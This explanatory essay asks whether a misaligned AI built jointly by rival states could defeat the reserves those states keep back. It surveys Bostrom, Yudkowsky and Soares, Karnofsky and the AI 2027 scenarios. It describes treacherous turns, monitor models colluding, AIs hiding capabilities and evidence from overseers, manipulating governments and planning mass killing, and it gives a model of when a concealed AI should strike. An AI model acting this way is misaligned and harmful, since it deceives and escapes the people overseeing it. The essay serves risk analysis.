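# Whether one far more capable AI would have a decisive advantage over the reserves of many states

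## The question and its terms

A decisive strategic advantage is a superiority great enough for one agent, whether a state, a company or a machine, to achieve complete world domination. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and writers on artificial intelligence have since used it to ask whether an AI much more capable than people could overpower everybody else. They usually imagine a race, in which one company or country builds such an AI first. A less familiar setting is a truce. Rival states, afraid of losing the race or of fighting a war over it, together build a successor AI far more capable than any other system and give it wide authority over their economies and armed forces. Each state also keeps reserves in case the successor AI fails them. The question is whether those reserves would be of any use if the successor AI were misaligned,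 meaning that it pursued goals its makers did not intend.

A single AI shared by rival states is still hypothetical. The American and Chinese heads of state agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), from CISS, a research center at Tsinghua University, but a dialogue is far short of a shared AI. The fears that would push rivals to build one are familiar. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) names three dangers of racing: a rival may overtake you, the race may start a war, and humanity may lose control of the AI. Building the AI jointly addresses the first two dangers but does not change the third. According to the paper, a state with a decisive advantage could turn international relations from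 anarchy into hierarchy, and an AI that escaped control might itself be at the top of that hierarchy.

### An example: Consensus-1

The most detailed pictures of such a successor are fictional. *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form, was published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025. In the ending where the race continues, an American AI called Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart arm their countries through 2028 and then propose peace. They agree to design a joint AI, Consensus-1, to replace them both, and people believe it wants both countries to flourish. The deal is a real compromise between the two AIs, but both are misaligned, and Consensus-1 inherits their goals. It has no rival and can use a robot economy that was already producing a million robots a month before the deal. It waits until mid-2030 to improve its chances of success, then kills nearly everyone with biological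 weapons.

In the scenario, rivals accept the successor AI because engineers who can align an AI to a written specification can also align one to a treaty. The two sides replace their old AIs with the new one in stages. A side that cheats when the swap is 30% complete has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the treaty AI, and all of its adversary's infrastructure. Either side could hide a data center, but once the new AI runs most of a country's hardware, it will use that hardware to search for the hidden site. This is a problem for any state that wants to keep reserves, because a hidden data center violates the treaty, and the same alignment that lets rivals trust the deal directs the AI to find what they held back.

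*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, tells the story differently. Three AIs, two of them misaligned, design Consensus-1 to enforce an arms control treaty and, secretly, to divide outer space among themselves. Consensus-1 runs on chips that can run nothing else, and within a year it occupies most of the world's AI hardware. Governments ban AI research in the meantime and later allow it under a speed limit. This Consensus-1 acts as an arbiter and exterminates nobody, while the misaligned AIs leave Earth and take three quarters of the universe. Many leaders accept the arrangement because they think the treaty is narrower than it is and see few alternatives to war.

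These stories show what the arrangement might look like, but not that it is likely. In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen doubts that the weaker of two AIs could even verify that the stronger one was building their successor honestly.

### What states might keep back

Reserves differ in what they are for.

- Weapons, nuclear ones above all, threaten retaliation. They could also destroy the data centers, chip factories and power stations that the successor AI depends on.
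- Undeclared computers give a state somewhere to run AI outside the successor's control.
- Older AI models can watch the successor for signs of trouble, and can take over skilled work if people have to switch it off.
- Manually run infrastructure, such as a water system that works without networked software, keeps a population alive while everything else is down.
- Trained people have to operate all of this, which matters more the longer AI has been doing their jobs.

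*AI 2027* includes several of these reserves, and they fail in different ways. OpenBrain, the fictional company that builds Agent-5, sets three older models to monitor it. Two are too far behind to understand what they are watching, and the third is colluding with Agent-5. Officials plan an emergency shutdown system for data centers, but Agent-5 makes sure that no evidence appears that would alarm its overseers. Sailors on submarines and people in bunkers survive the plague, but drones then hunt them down. Fixing one of these failures might not fix the others, since better monitoring, for example, would not have protected the sailors from the drones.

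### What counts as a decisive advantage

In *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter, Katja Grace (2014) gives his definition of a decisive advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The holder might not use this advantage, but if it does, the result may be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that this agency can, among other things, prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a machine.

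Bostrom worries that a bad singleton would remove remedies that people now take for granted. When a single state goes wrong, other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people can emigrate, and better-run countries provide a model for reform. If a singleton goes wrong, there is nobody outside it who could help. Reserves are an attempt to preserve a small outside source of help.

The advantage is always relative to the opponents. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 and might not be enough today. So nobody can read the advantage off the AI alone. The same successor AI might have it over states that kept nothing and lack it over states that kept a good deal. (This makes it easy to beg the question. Anyone who describes the successor AI as having a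 decisive strategic advantage has already decided that the reserves don't work.)

Capability alone is not enough for a decisive advantage either. Grace points out that copies of an AI could together outperform all of humanity without dominating anyone, if different parties controlled them. A successor AI that enforces one treaty everywhere is much closer to a single unit than AI products with many owners are.

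Another common distinction in writing on AI risk is between a unilateral advantage, where one AI could take over without help from any other, and a coordination advantage, where several AIs could take over if they worked together. (A looser possibility is that many AIs seize power at around the same time without any agreement, and people lose control to all of them.) A world with many powerful AIs has some protection against a unilateral takeover, since the others can hold any one of them in check, but they may join the takeover instead. Building a joint successor turns the coordination problem into the unilateral one. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart each have to reckon with the other until Consensus-1 replaces them both, leaving no other AI whose refusal would matter.

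"Complete world domination" is hard to apply to a particular case, and Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* offers a more usable test. An actor has a decisive advantage if it has both the unilateral ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, while it goes on developing. Pimpale argues that an actor who can do this permanently will eventually dominate. Bostrom left the willingness to use an advantage out of the definition. Pimpale includes it because many actors are averse to risk or have moral or political constraints, and a pathway that an agent would never use is hardly an advantage for that agent. In the early Cold War, which Pimpale treats elsewhere as a close analogue, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers wanted a preventive war, but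 Eisenhower balked at the number of dead. A democracy would not use a weapon that killed 99% of humanity, though a terrorist group might find it acceptable. A misaligned AI might too, in which case it would have more pathways open to it than any government.

The test shows that reserves would have to either keep a technological effort alive somewhere the successor AI cannot stop it, or keep the means to wreck the successor's own development. A submarine with a full load of missiles but no working port might be able to wreck that development for a while, but it contributes nothing to the technological effort.

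Pimpale also allows for victory without a war. An enforceable treaty that created one international AI project and strongly punished countries that defected would give the project's collective leadership a decisive advantage. By that standard, states that ban rival AI development already give the misaligned successor AI much of what a conqueror would want.

### Domination and denial

Defeating an opponent is harder than keeping it from getting what it wants. Naval strategists make this distinction between sea control, the ability to use a stretch of water for one's own purposes in wartime, and sea denial, which means keeping the enemy from using it. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Getting Sea Control Right* describes denial as the principal objective of the weaker side. Ukraine, with practically no navy, recently broke Russia's control of the Black Sea and achieved denial there, as *Technological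 maturity for Jeune École* recounts. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), it did so without destroying the Russian fleet or matching it ship for ship.

According to Carnegie's analysis, Ukraine has to keep Russia's fleet paralyzed indefinitely, because the fleet still exists and would keep threatening ports and shipping if it were strong. A weaker side that relies on denial therefore has to keep it up.

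People often merge two questions about the successor AI. One is whether the reserves could defeat it by switching it off everywhere and putting people back in charge. The other is whether they could deny it lasting control, or deter it from trying, by making its losses from the attempt outweigh its gains. Even if the reserves could not defeat it, they might still be able to do this. The 2026 scenario contains an example with the roles reversed. Its two misaligned AIs put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10% and would probably lose an open war. But because they have conventional and biological weapons and the other side is anxious to avoid the deaths, they come away with three quarters of outer space. Whether a threat by the reserves would work as well against the successor AI depends on what it stands to lose and whether it believes the threat.

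States could deny an AI a decisive advantage and still not be safe. Kaj Sotala, who writes on AI risk, uses a lower threshold, the major strategic advantage, which an AI reaches when it is strong enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, whether or not it could rule afterwards. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, mentions an AI that acts too early and "merely" kills hundreds of millions of people. He adds that an AI that turns on its makers may want only room to act on its own, not control of the world. In that case, reserves built to prevent conquest would be designed for the wrong threat.

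### The argument that reserves are futile

The case against reserves borrows from two positions that Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe. On what they call the dominance doctrine, whoever first automates AI research pulls so far ahead that nobody can catch up. Its AI then produces new weapons and defenses, perhaps missile defenses that undo mutual destruction or cyberattacks that disable retaliation, and with these the leader can neutralize every opponent cheaply and at little risk. The extinction doctrine largely agrees about the pace and extent of AI development but denies that anyone would stay in control of the AI. Put them together, with states as the opponents and the AI acting for itself, and the argument goes like this:

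1. The capability gap is large: the successor AI is far better than the best minds and machines on the reserve side at the tasks the contest turns on.
2. A gap that large yields far superior plans and technology.
3. Plans and technology of that quality overcome any quantity of reserves.
4. They do so before the states can use the reserves.
5. So the reserves are futile.

People who dispute the size of the gap argue mainly about lead time, which is how long a rival would need to reach the leading AI's current level, and about how good the older models in reserve would be. The gap also depends on the task, and what matters here is performance on tasks such as finding submarines. An AI could be only somewhat better than its predecessors at that, even if it were enormously better at mathematics.

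A different objection is to the step from a large gap to superior plans and technology. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who rejects the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. People who think war, institutions and physics limit any mind object on similar grounds. Evidence about how much a better player can achieve with fewer forces is relevant to this step and to the third premise.

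The phrase "any quantity" makes the third premise a strong claim, since it covers ten thousand missile submarines as well as ten. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, and a state could still retaliate after absorbing a first attack (a secure second strike), the premise is false for at least one kind of reserve. But an AI that can gain numbers and resources of its own does not have to rely on quality alone.

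The fourth premise is about time. Turning plans into weapons and factories takes time, and the skeptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite object that somebody has to buy, build and learn to use even a brilliant invention before it changes anything. Energy, materials and the duration of experiments may be bottlenecks, because more thinking cannot quickly replace them. The reserves also need time to respond. Somebody has to notice that something is wrong, decide to act and get an order through, and a system that works offline is of little use if the people who run it die before the order arrives.

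"Overcome" can mean that the AI eventually wins, or that it disables the reserves before they do any serious harm. The reserves are futile only if the AI can do the second. Reserves that could not save their owners might still deter the AI if they could destroy most of its data centers. The fourth premise has to rule out this possibility, which makes it more important to the argument than its place at the end of the list suggests.

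Much of the earlier debate about these premises assumed an AI project that starts small. The researcher Paul Christiano, in a dissent included in Grace's summary, calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought unlikely. The required increase depends heavily on the starting share. If output is simply resources multiplied by productivity, an agent holding a share *s* of the world's resources equals everyone else once it is (1 − *s*)/*s* times as productive. That is 9,999 times for a share of one ten-thousandth and nine times for a tenth, while an agent with half the resources needs no advantage. The formula is crude because it treats chips and wheat fields as the same kind of resource, but a successor AI to which the states have given chips, factories and permissions starts with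 a much larger share than a small project, so it needs a much smaller productivity advantage.

Pimpale thinks a decisive advantage is less likely if AI improves over months or years, because several projects then advance together and none gets far ahead. That reasoning doesn't apply when the states have stopped building rivals. Even if the successor AI improves slowly, a lead that competitors might have closed within months can last as long as the ban.

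The states have one advantage in that they hand over authority in stages and know when they are doing it. In the *AI 2027* story, Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup at the end of 2027, but people could probably still shut it down, and it holds off. By 2030 they have given its successor so much authority that the option of shutting it down no longer matters.

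## The view that a wide enough gap makes any reserve useless

The two main sources for the view that reserves would be useless are Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president. Both books are about any AI far more capable than everyone who might oppose it. Neither is about an AI that rival states build together, but the reasoning carries over to a successor AI facing states with reserves. Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome is easy to predict even if the route to it isn't. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), people who build superhuman AI lose control of it by default. The book's chapter on a fight with such an AI is titled "We'd Lose". It answers several objections listed in the book's online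 *Resources for Chapter 6*, including that an AI is stuck inside a computer and that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics.

### Bostrom's takeover scenario

*Superintelligence 8* lists the six abilities that Bostrom thinks would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, researching new technology and making money. He calls them superpowers, and an AI has one only if it is substantially better at it than the rest of civilization combined. An AI may not need to start with all six, since one that is very good at AI research could use that skill to give itself social skills.

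His scenario has four phases. In the first, people do most of the work to improve the AI. In the second, the AI takes over that work and improves itself so fast that an intelligence explosion follows. In the third, it makes a long-term plan in secret, pretends to be friendly, and escapes from human control if it has to. In the fourth, it is strong enough to carry out the plan openly, perhaps starting by killing people to remove opposition.

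Reserves are most exposed in the third phase, when the AI can look for them and work out how to disable them while their owners still trust it. A successor AI would have less to do in secret than the AI in Bostrom's story. The states would already have given it data centers, factories and a place in their armed forces, so it wouldn't have to escape from a laboratory or steal hardware.

Bostrom concludes, "without knowing anything about the detailed means", that a superintelligence would probably turn the Earth's resources to its own goals. He assumes that the AI has no intellectual peers and that people have arranged no effective safety measures in advance. States that ban rival AIs make the first assumption true. The second would be false if reserves were an effective safety measure, so the conclusion can't be used to prove that they aren't. Bostrom has a separate reason for doubting them.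 According to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's central argument, limiting what a superintelligence can do is unreliable because it will probably see ways of acting on the world that people do not.

### Waiting until it expects to win

An AI that reveals hostile aims while people can still switch it off will probably lose its chance of achieving them. An AI with bad aims therefore does best to behave well, as does one with good aims, so people can't tell the two apart by watching. Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when the hostile AI's behavior changes. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 statement of the institute's case, predicts that a superintelligent adversary "will not offer a fair fight" and will make itself indispensable or undetectable until it can strike decisively.

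Concealment gives the reserves' owners no warning. It can also let the reserves decay without the AI touching them, because years of excellent service from the AI make the reserves look like a waste of money. A legislature that has watched the AI run the power grid without a fault for ten years may not want to keep paying crews to run it by hand.

An AI that waits, though, risks being exposed or replaced. Suppose it would succeed with probability *p* if it acted now and *q* if it waited and was not exposed or replaced first, and that the probability of being exposed or replaced is *d*. If failure is worth nothing to it, it waits as long as (1 − *d*)*q* is greater than *p*. With *p* = 0.6, *q* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.2, waiting gives it a 72% chance and acting now gives it 60%, so it waits. If *d* is 0.4, waiting gives it only 54%, so it acts now. States that might replace the AI at any time could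 therefore provoke an earlier attempt with a lower chance of success, which would not necessarily be good for the people who lived through it. Sotala thinks the threshold for a first treacherous turn could vary considerably with an AI's goals and assets, and an AI that fears being overtaken by a stronger one may turn well before it could win outright.

An AI may also accept risks that governments refuse. The United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to dominate the world, partly because it was reluctant to kill on a vast scale. Ben Walker, in Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, draws on Bostrom for two other restraints: people are reluctant to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, and a coalition that holds together against an enemy may split once it is winning. According to Bostrom, none of these restraints need apply to an AI, which could be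 a single coherent agent with no public to answer to.

The point about risk is the least secure part of this argument because it depends on what the AI wants. A successor AI that already runs most of the economy has a lot to lose, so it has reason to be cautious if what it has satisfies its goals nearly as well as total control would. But if its goals call for as many resources as possible, including those in outer space, what it has on Earth is small compared with what it could gain, and a gamble looks better.

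### Turning the holders of reserves against each other

Reserves belong to states that distrust one another, and the AI could exploit that distrust. In the discussion under Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter, someone objected that the conquistadors needed local allies to win. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have allies too. Its takeover might look more like a world war between human factions than like robots against humans, with the AI advising one side or secretly manipulating events, and somehow in charge at the end. Diego Caleiro, another participant, suggested that an AI whose power was growing too slowly could also break up cooperation among its opponents. He compared this to the Italian mafia, which controls part of the police and destroys coordination in the rest.

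The treaty would make this easier. If the successor AI monitors compliance, each state depends on it to learn whether the others are cheating. Some will be, because a prudent state would keep undeclared computers in reserve. The AI could truthfully tell one government about another's hidden data center whenever it suited the AI. It could also invent a violation, and the accused state might be unable to clear its name without opening its real reserves to inspection. The reserves could also make states fear each other, since missiles kept in case the AI turns hostile can reach neighboring countries too.

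States could reduce the suspicion by agreeing openly on what reserves each may keep. Declared reserves would be weak evidence of treachery, but the AI would then know where they are.

An AI might achieve more by persuading states than by causing quarrels among them. Walker imagines a digital version of the Baruch plan, the 1946 American proposal to put nuclear weapons under an international agency. In this version, a country with a superintelligent system persuades the others to give up their own AI for the sake of global unity. States that share a joint successor have already done this voluntarily, so the AI would only have to persuade them to go further.

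### Options and technology the other side does not know about

Holders of this view put less weight on the means described so far, which a clever human conspirator would recognize, than on means that nobody on the other side would recognize. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds or predict sharply what it can and can't do. In the strong form, the agent's strategy depends on facts its opponents don't know. His example is an air conditioner. Someone in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house could understand running river water over the walls, but would not see why an air conditioner was a good solution if shown a sketch of one with no explanation.

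People design the defenses of a reserve against attacks they can describe. A bunker protects against blast, and disconnecting a computer from the network protects it from attacks over that network. If an attack depends on a fact that nobody in the defense ministry knows, the bunker's designers could see the plan for the attack and not recognize the threat.

MIRI expects the AI to win mainly because of its technology, and compares the gap to that between a 21st-century army and an 11th-century one. It proposes that the AI would be at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at 10,000 times normal speed. Those scientists would do about two hundred years of thinking each week. If progress required only thinking, they would cover the thousand years between the two armies in a little over five weeks.

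MIRI concedes that faster thinking doesn't speed up everything else equally. A car that is 100 times faster won't let you finish your shopping 100 times sooner, because of traffic and the time you spend in the store, and slow experiments would similarly hold the AI back. But it argues that a fast thinker can arrange to need fewer experiments. Google's programmers test several designs a day because testing is cheap, while designers of space probes plan carefully and run simulations because each launch is expensive. A mind 10,000 times faster than a person's would have a similar reason to plan carefully, because even a short test would seem like a long wait. MIRI also expects the AI to favor very small machinery, which it could build and test much faster than human-scale machinery.

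The comparison with the 11th century is hard to dispute as a claim about large gaps in technology. No number of knights would make much difference to a modern air force. But the comparison doesn't show that a gap in intelligence would produce a technological gap of that size in time. Some states today also have nuclear missiles, which nobody had in the 11th century.

### Why failing to name the winning move is no comfort

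Skeptics often ask exactly how an AI would neutralize, say, a fleet of missile submarines, and are reassured when no one has a good answer. Yudkowsky's reply, in his essay *Belief in Intelligence*, begins with the chess champion Garry Kasparov. A weak player can't predict Kasparov's moves, because if he could, he could play as well as Kasparov by making them himself. He can't even tell Kasparov's style from an ordinary grandmaster's, since his best guess in any position is the same for both. But he can predict that Kasparov will beat the grandmaster, and that prediction has content because it could turn out to be false.

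Yudkowsky's second example is a friend who drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict which way the car will turn at the next corner, but you are confident that it will end up at the airport. You would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of town and took different streets.

On this view, a general who finds a flaw in each of ten imagined attacks learns only that the AI would not use those ten. MIRI thinks people could anticipate a hundred lines of attack and still have covered only a small fraction of those possible. One would expect the general to be unable to name an eleventh attack whether or not one exists, so that inability is weak evidence of safety.

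Being unable to foresee a far more capable AI's moves is also weak evidence of danger. The prediction that Kasparov will win rests on his long record against strong players, and the prediction that a friend will get you to the airport rests on background knowledge. Yudkowsky says you must know that the friend wants you to catch your flight, plans well enough and knows the city. You must also know that there is a road, because if a flood has cut off the airport, the friend's driving skill won't get you there. The argument from unforeseeable moves explains how one can be confident of a result without knowing the steps, but someone still has to show that the result is possible. No AI has a comparable record of defeating nuclear-armed states.

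### Why more reserves of the same kind do not help

People who hold this view argue that a hundred submarines would be no safer than one, because they would all share whatever weakness the AI found in the first. Engineers call it common-mode failure when one cause disables many supposedly independent things at once.

Suppose a state has *n* reserves and the AI would disable each of them with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them fail is *p*ⁿ. With *p* at one half and ten reserves, it is about one in a thousand. Now suppose there is also a probability *c* that the AI finds a flaw common to them all. The chance of total failure becomes

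*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ,

which never falls below *c*, however large *n* is. If *c* is 0.3, the state loses everything about 30% of the time with ten reserves and 30% of the time with ten thousand. Someone who expects the AI to know important facts that its opponents lack will think *c* is much closer to one.

Adding different kinds of reserves protects states better than adding more of the same kind, because a software flaw that disables missiles will not stop a hand pump. But reserves that look different to their owners may share a weakness. Nearly all of them need living people willing to use them, so an AI that could kill or mislead those people would not have to defeat the equipment.

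MIRI adds that the AI can try many approaches at the same time and that "only one of them needs to work". Twenty independent attempts with a 10% chance each would give it an 88% chance of at least one success. That calculation is right if a single success ends the contest, but an AI that has to disarm its opponents must succeed against every reserve that could do it unacceptable harm. With a 95% chance against each of ten independent kinds of reserve, it would have only about a 60% chance of succeeding against all of them. Attempts are also risky for an AI whose safety depends on concealment, since one visible failure could alert everyone.

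Whether diverse reserves help depends on whether the AI can find a single way around all of them. Proponents of this view think a sufficiently intelligent AI would find one, but opponents can fairly ask why anyone should think such a way exists.

### Does being better at everything mean winning from anywhere?

An AI that is better at every cognitive task would not necessarily win from every starting position. Yudkowsky himself points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, because people can play tic-tac-toe perfectly too. In chess, a player in a lost position wins only if the opponent makes a mistake, so games where the stronger player starts with fewer pieces are instructive.

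Yudkowsky thinks the lesson of his own tic-tac-toe example doesn't carry over to the real world, which offers so many more options. Even a game of tic-tac-toe takes place inside the world, and a player that could get a message out might pay a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face. MIRI likewise thinks a smarter adversary is much harder to outmaneuver in life than in chess.

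This is reasonable to believe, but it is an additional premise, and the argument needs it to be true of these particular states, with their weapons, people and mistakes. In chess, the two sides start with equal forces and the loser's only remaining option is to resign, but a state that is losing to an AI might still be able to destroy the power stations they both depend on. Ernest Davis also challenges the premise in his review of Bostrom's book. Bostrom compares a superintelligence's relation to people with that of a person to a mouse, and Davis asks what would follow if it were more like that of an elephant, which has a far larger brain than a mouse but does not rule mice.

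Some arguments for this view build the conclusion into a definition. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, defines artificial superintelligence as an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". That definition is sensible for a treaty meant to prevent such an AI, but in an argument about reserves it makes "a superintelligence could destroy us" true by definition, leaving only the question of whether the successor AI is a superintelligence. Bostrom's superpowers are defined in a similar way, since an AI has the strategic one only if it already plans better than the rest of civilization combined, including the reserves. James Fearon makes a closely related objection to hypotheses that set no limit on the AI's powers.

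Even an AI that met the treaty's definition might not have a decisive strategic advantage. Domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, as the EA Forum entry notes, and could require invulnerability to present and future attacks.

Critics have made the general complaint before. In a review also called *Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) accepts that the case has some logical foundation but objects that Bostrom and Yudkowsky often treat arguments that disaster is possible as if they showed it to be likely. Lawfare's reviewers of the 2025 book list whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions the book does not settle. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) called their reply to the book *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. That charge is only partly fair to Yudkowsky's reasoning, because the claim that the AI would win is as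 falsifiable as the claim that Kasparov would win at chess, even though nobody wants to test it.

### The limit of intelligence and the first successor AI

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two claims as one. The first is that some possible intelligence could defeat any reserves today's states could assemble, and the second is that the first successor AI those states build could do so. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala separates the underlying questions of how much more capable than people AIs can become and how much time and how many resources that would take.

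The examples in this section mostly support the claim that a wide enough gap would make any reserve useless. Air conditioners and 21st-century armies show what a thousand years of discoveries can do, and there is little reason to think that people have discovered nearly everything that could be discovered. A newly built AI might be in a weaker position. According to The Spectator, Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that a new superintelligence would probably need people at first and might have to manipulate them. If an AI depended on the crews of power stations, killing them would threaten its own electricity supply.

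People who hold this view reply that the first successor AI would soon become the much stronger one. MIRI points to Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and far surpassed every human player in three days. Evolution could not easily enlarge the human brain, partly because of the width of the birth canal, but engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Bostrom, as SuperSummary outlines his account, describes a crossover point after which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and the feedback becomes powerful. He considers a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, and writes in *Superintelligence* that a lead of months in strong superintelligence could be enough to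 suppress every rival.

Concealment makes this reply stronger. If the first successor AI couldn't defeat the reserves, it could do its job well, improve, and wait until it could. The reserves would not keep pace, because the treaty forbids the states to build better AIs, and reserves such as missiles and hand pumps don't improve by themselves. Even if a state proved that its reserves could beat the AI on the day of the handover, it would know little about whether they could five years later.

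Go supports this view less than it seems to, because AlphaGo Zero learned by playing millions of games against itself, each of them quick and with a certain result. An AI can practice programming or mathematics in much the same way, but it can't learn to defeat submarines by fighting a million real wars. It might improve rapidly in subjects it can practice on a computer and still be only moderately better at the tasks that would decide the contest.

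The reply also assumes that the states let the AI improve. They could cap its hardware, forbid it to modify itself, or insist on reviewing every new version. MIRI would expect an AI with bad aims to hide its abilities as well as its intentions. If it did, the states might not notice that a cap had failed. They would also be under pressure to lift the cap, since a more capable AI could do more of the work they had built it to do.

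## The view that numbers and resources decide, and that an AI can gain both

Limiting the successor AI's intelligence would not protect the reserves if the AI could outnumber the people who hold them. Holden Karnofsky made this argument in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He summarizes Bostrom's case about superpowers, then gives an argument that doesn't depend on it. Karnofsky thinks AIs with roughly human abilities could still kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone if, for whatever reason, they coordinated to overthrow humanity, because anyone with enough computers can run hundreds of millions of copies of the same AI. He doesn't expect rivalry among AIs to prevent this if they are willing to coordinate, because "what matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans".

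### How many copies there could be

Training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Whoever trains the first human-level AI therefore has the machines to run a great many copies as soon as training ends. Karnofsky counts computing power in floating-point operations, the single sums that a chip performs, and reasons like this:

1. Training the AI takes 10³⁰ operations.
2. Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second.
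3. The computing power that went into training could run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.
4. That is about 300 million years, so it could also run 300 million copies for a year each.

Such a workforce would be more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reservists, and equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. Karnofsky thinks this could quickly bring their number into the billions.

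Both inputs to the division are assumptions from 2022. Karnofsky adapted them from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report and supposed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036. His figure for training computation is ten times what the report expected to be available that year, and his figure for running each copy is a tenth of its central estimate. Using the report's central estimate for running each copy, with the same training figure, lowers the count to about 30 million. He notes that using all the report's central assumptions would give a higher count than his. The number of copies that could run at once also depends on how long training took. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 review of such estimates, gives 100 days as a common duration, and machines that could perform 10³⁰ operations in that time could run more than a billion of Karnofsky's copies at once.

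The largest known training run listed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, was Grok 4's. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a two-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. By his estimate of the computation each copy uses, that would be enough to run only about 160,000 copies for a year.

Researchers can now estimate how much computing power it takes to run an AI that does a person's work. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces about 240,000 tokens, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million workers. But on software tasks, GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do what a person does in a day, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two methods into an estimate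 of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million, and only for tasks that AI could already do. Dividing the same computing power by a common estimate of the human brain's would have given about 100,000.

A worldwide count is higher. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that Nvidia's newest chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second from a large open-weight model. That is enough for 50 million to 2 billion copies at ten tokens a second each, the rate Tom Davidson used in an earlier estimate for GPT-4. The low figure is the better guide to a population of working AIs because it is for requests with very long inputs, which are typical of AI agents.

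The first AIs to match top experts might be much scarcer, because they might need a lot of computing power for each task. *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* works through a case in which a company can afford $15 million worth of computing an hour and an AI expert costs $3,000 an hour, ten times as much as a human one. Since the AI works four hours for each hour a person works, the company gets the equivalent of 20,000 human experts. In the post's forecast, costs fall so quickly that the number could reach a million within a year. A state deciding what to hold back should therefore pay more attention to how many copies there will be a few years after the handover than to how many there are at the time.

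### Fast copies that work together

Karnofsky's copies are ordinary skilled workers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes far more capable ones in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He thinks the machines used to train a powerful AI could run millions of copies of it, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work separately or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups trained for particular jobs. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asks readers to imagine advising a government on national security when a country of 50 million such geniuses appears, able to take ten cognitive actions for every one that anyone else takes. He thinks this country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, but he rejects the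 idea that an AI would inevitably choose to.

Speed can partly substitute for numbers. According to AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a leading company at the end of 2027 could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Those copies would do about as much thinking as 50 million people. A successor AI could do its secret planning on a small part of its hardware while the rest did the work the states wanted. But reserves with a small share of the world's hardware could also do a great deal of thinking.

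*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists the advantages of digital minds over biological ones. They can read several books in seconds, think faster on better chips, hold far more in working memory and move from one computer to another. People can copy them exactly, including their memories, and copies of the same model can pool what they learn. All these advantages grow with computing power.

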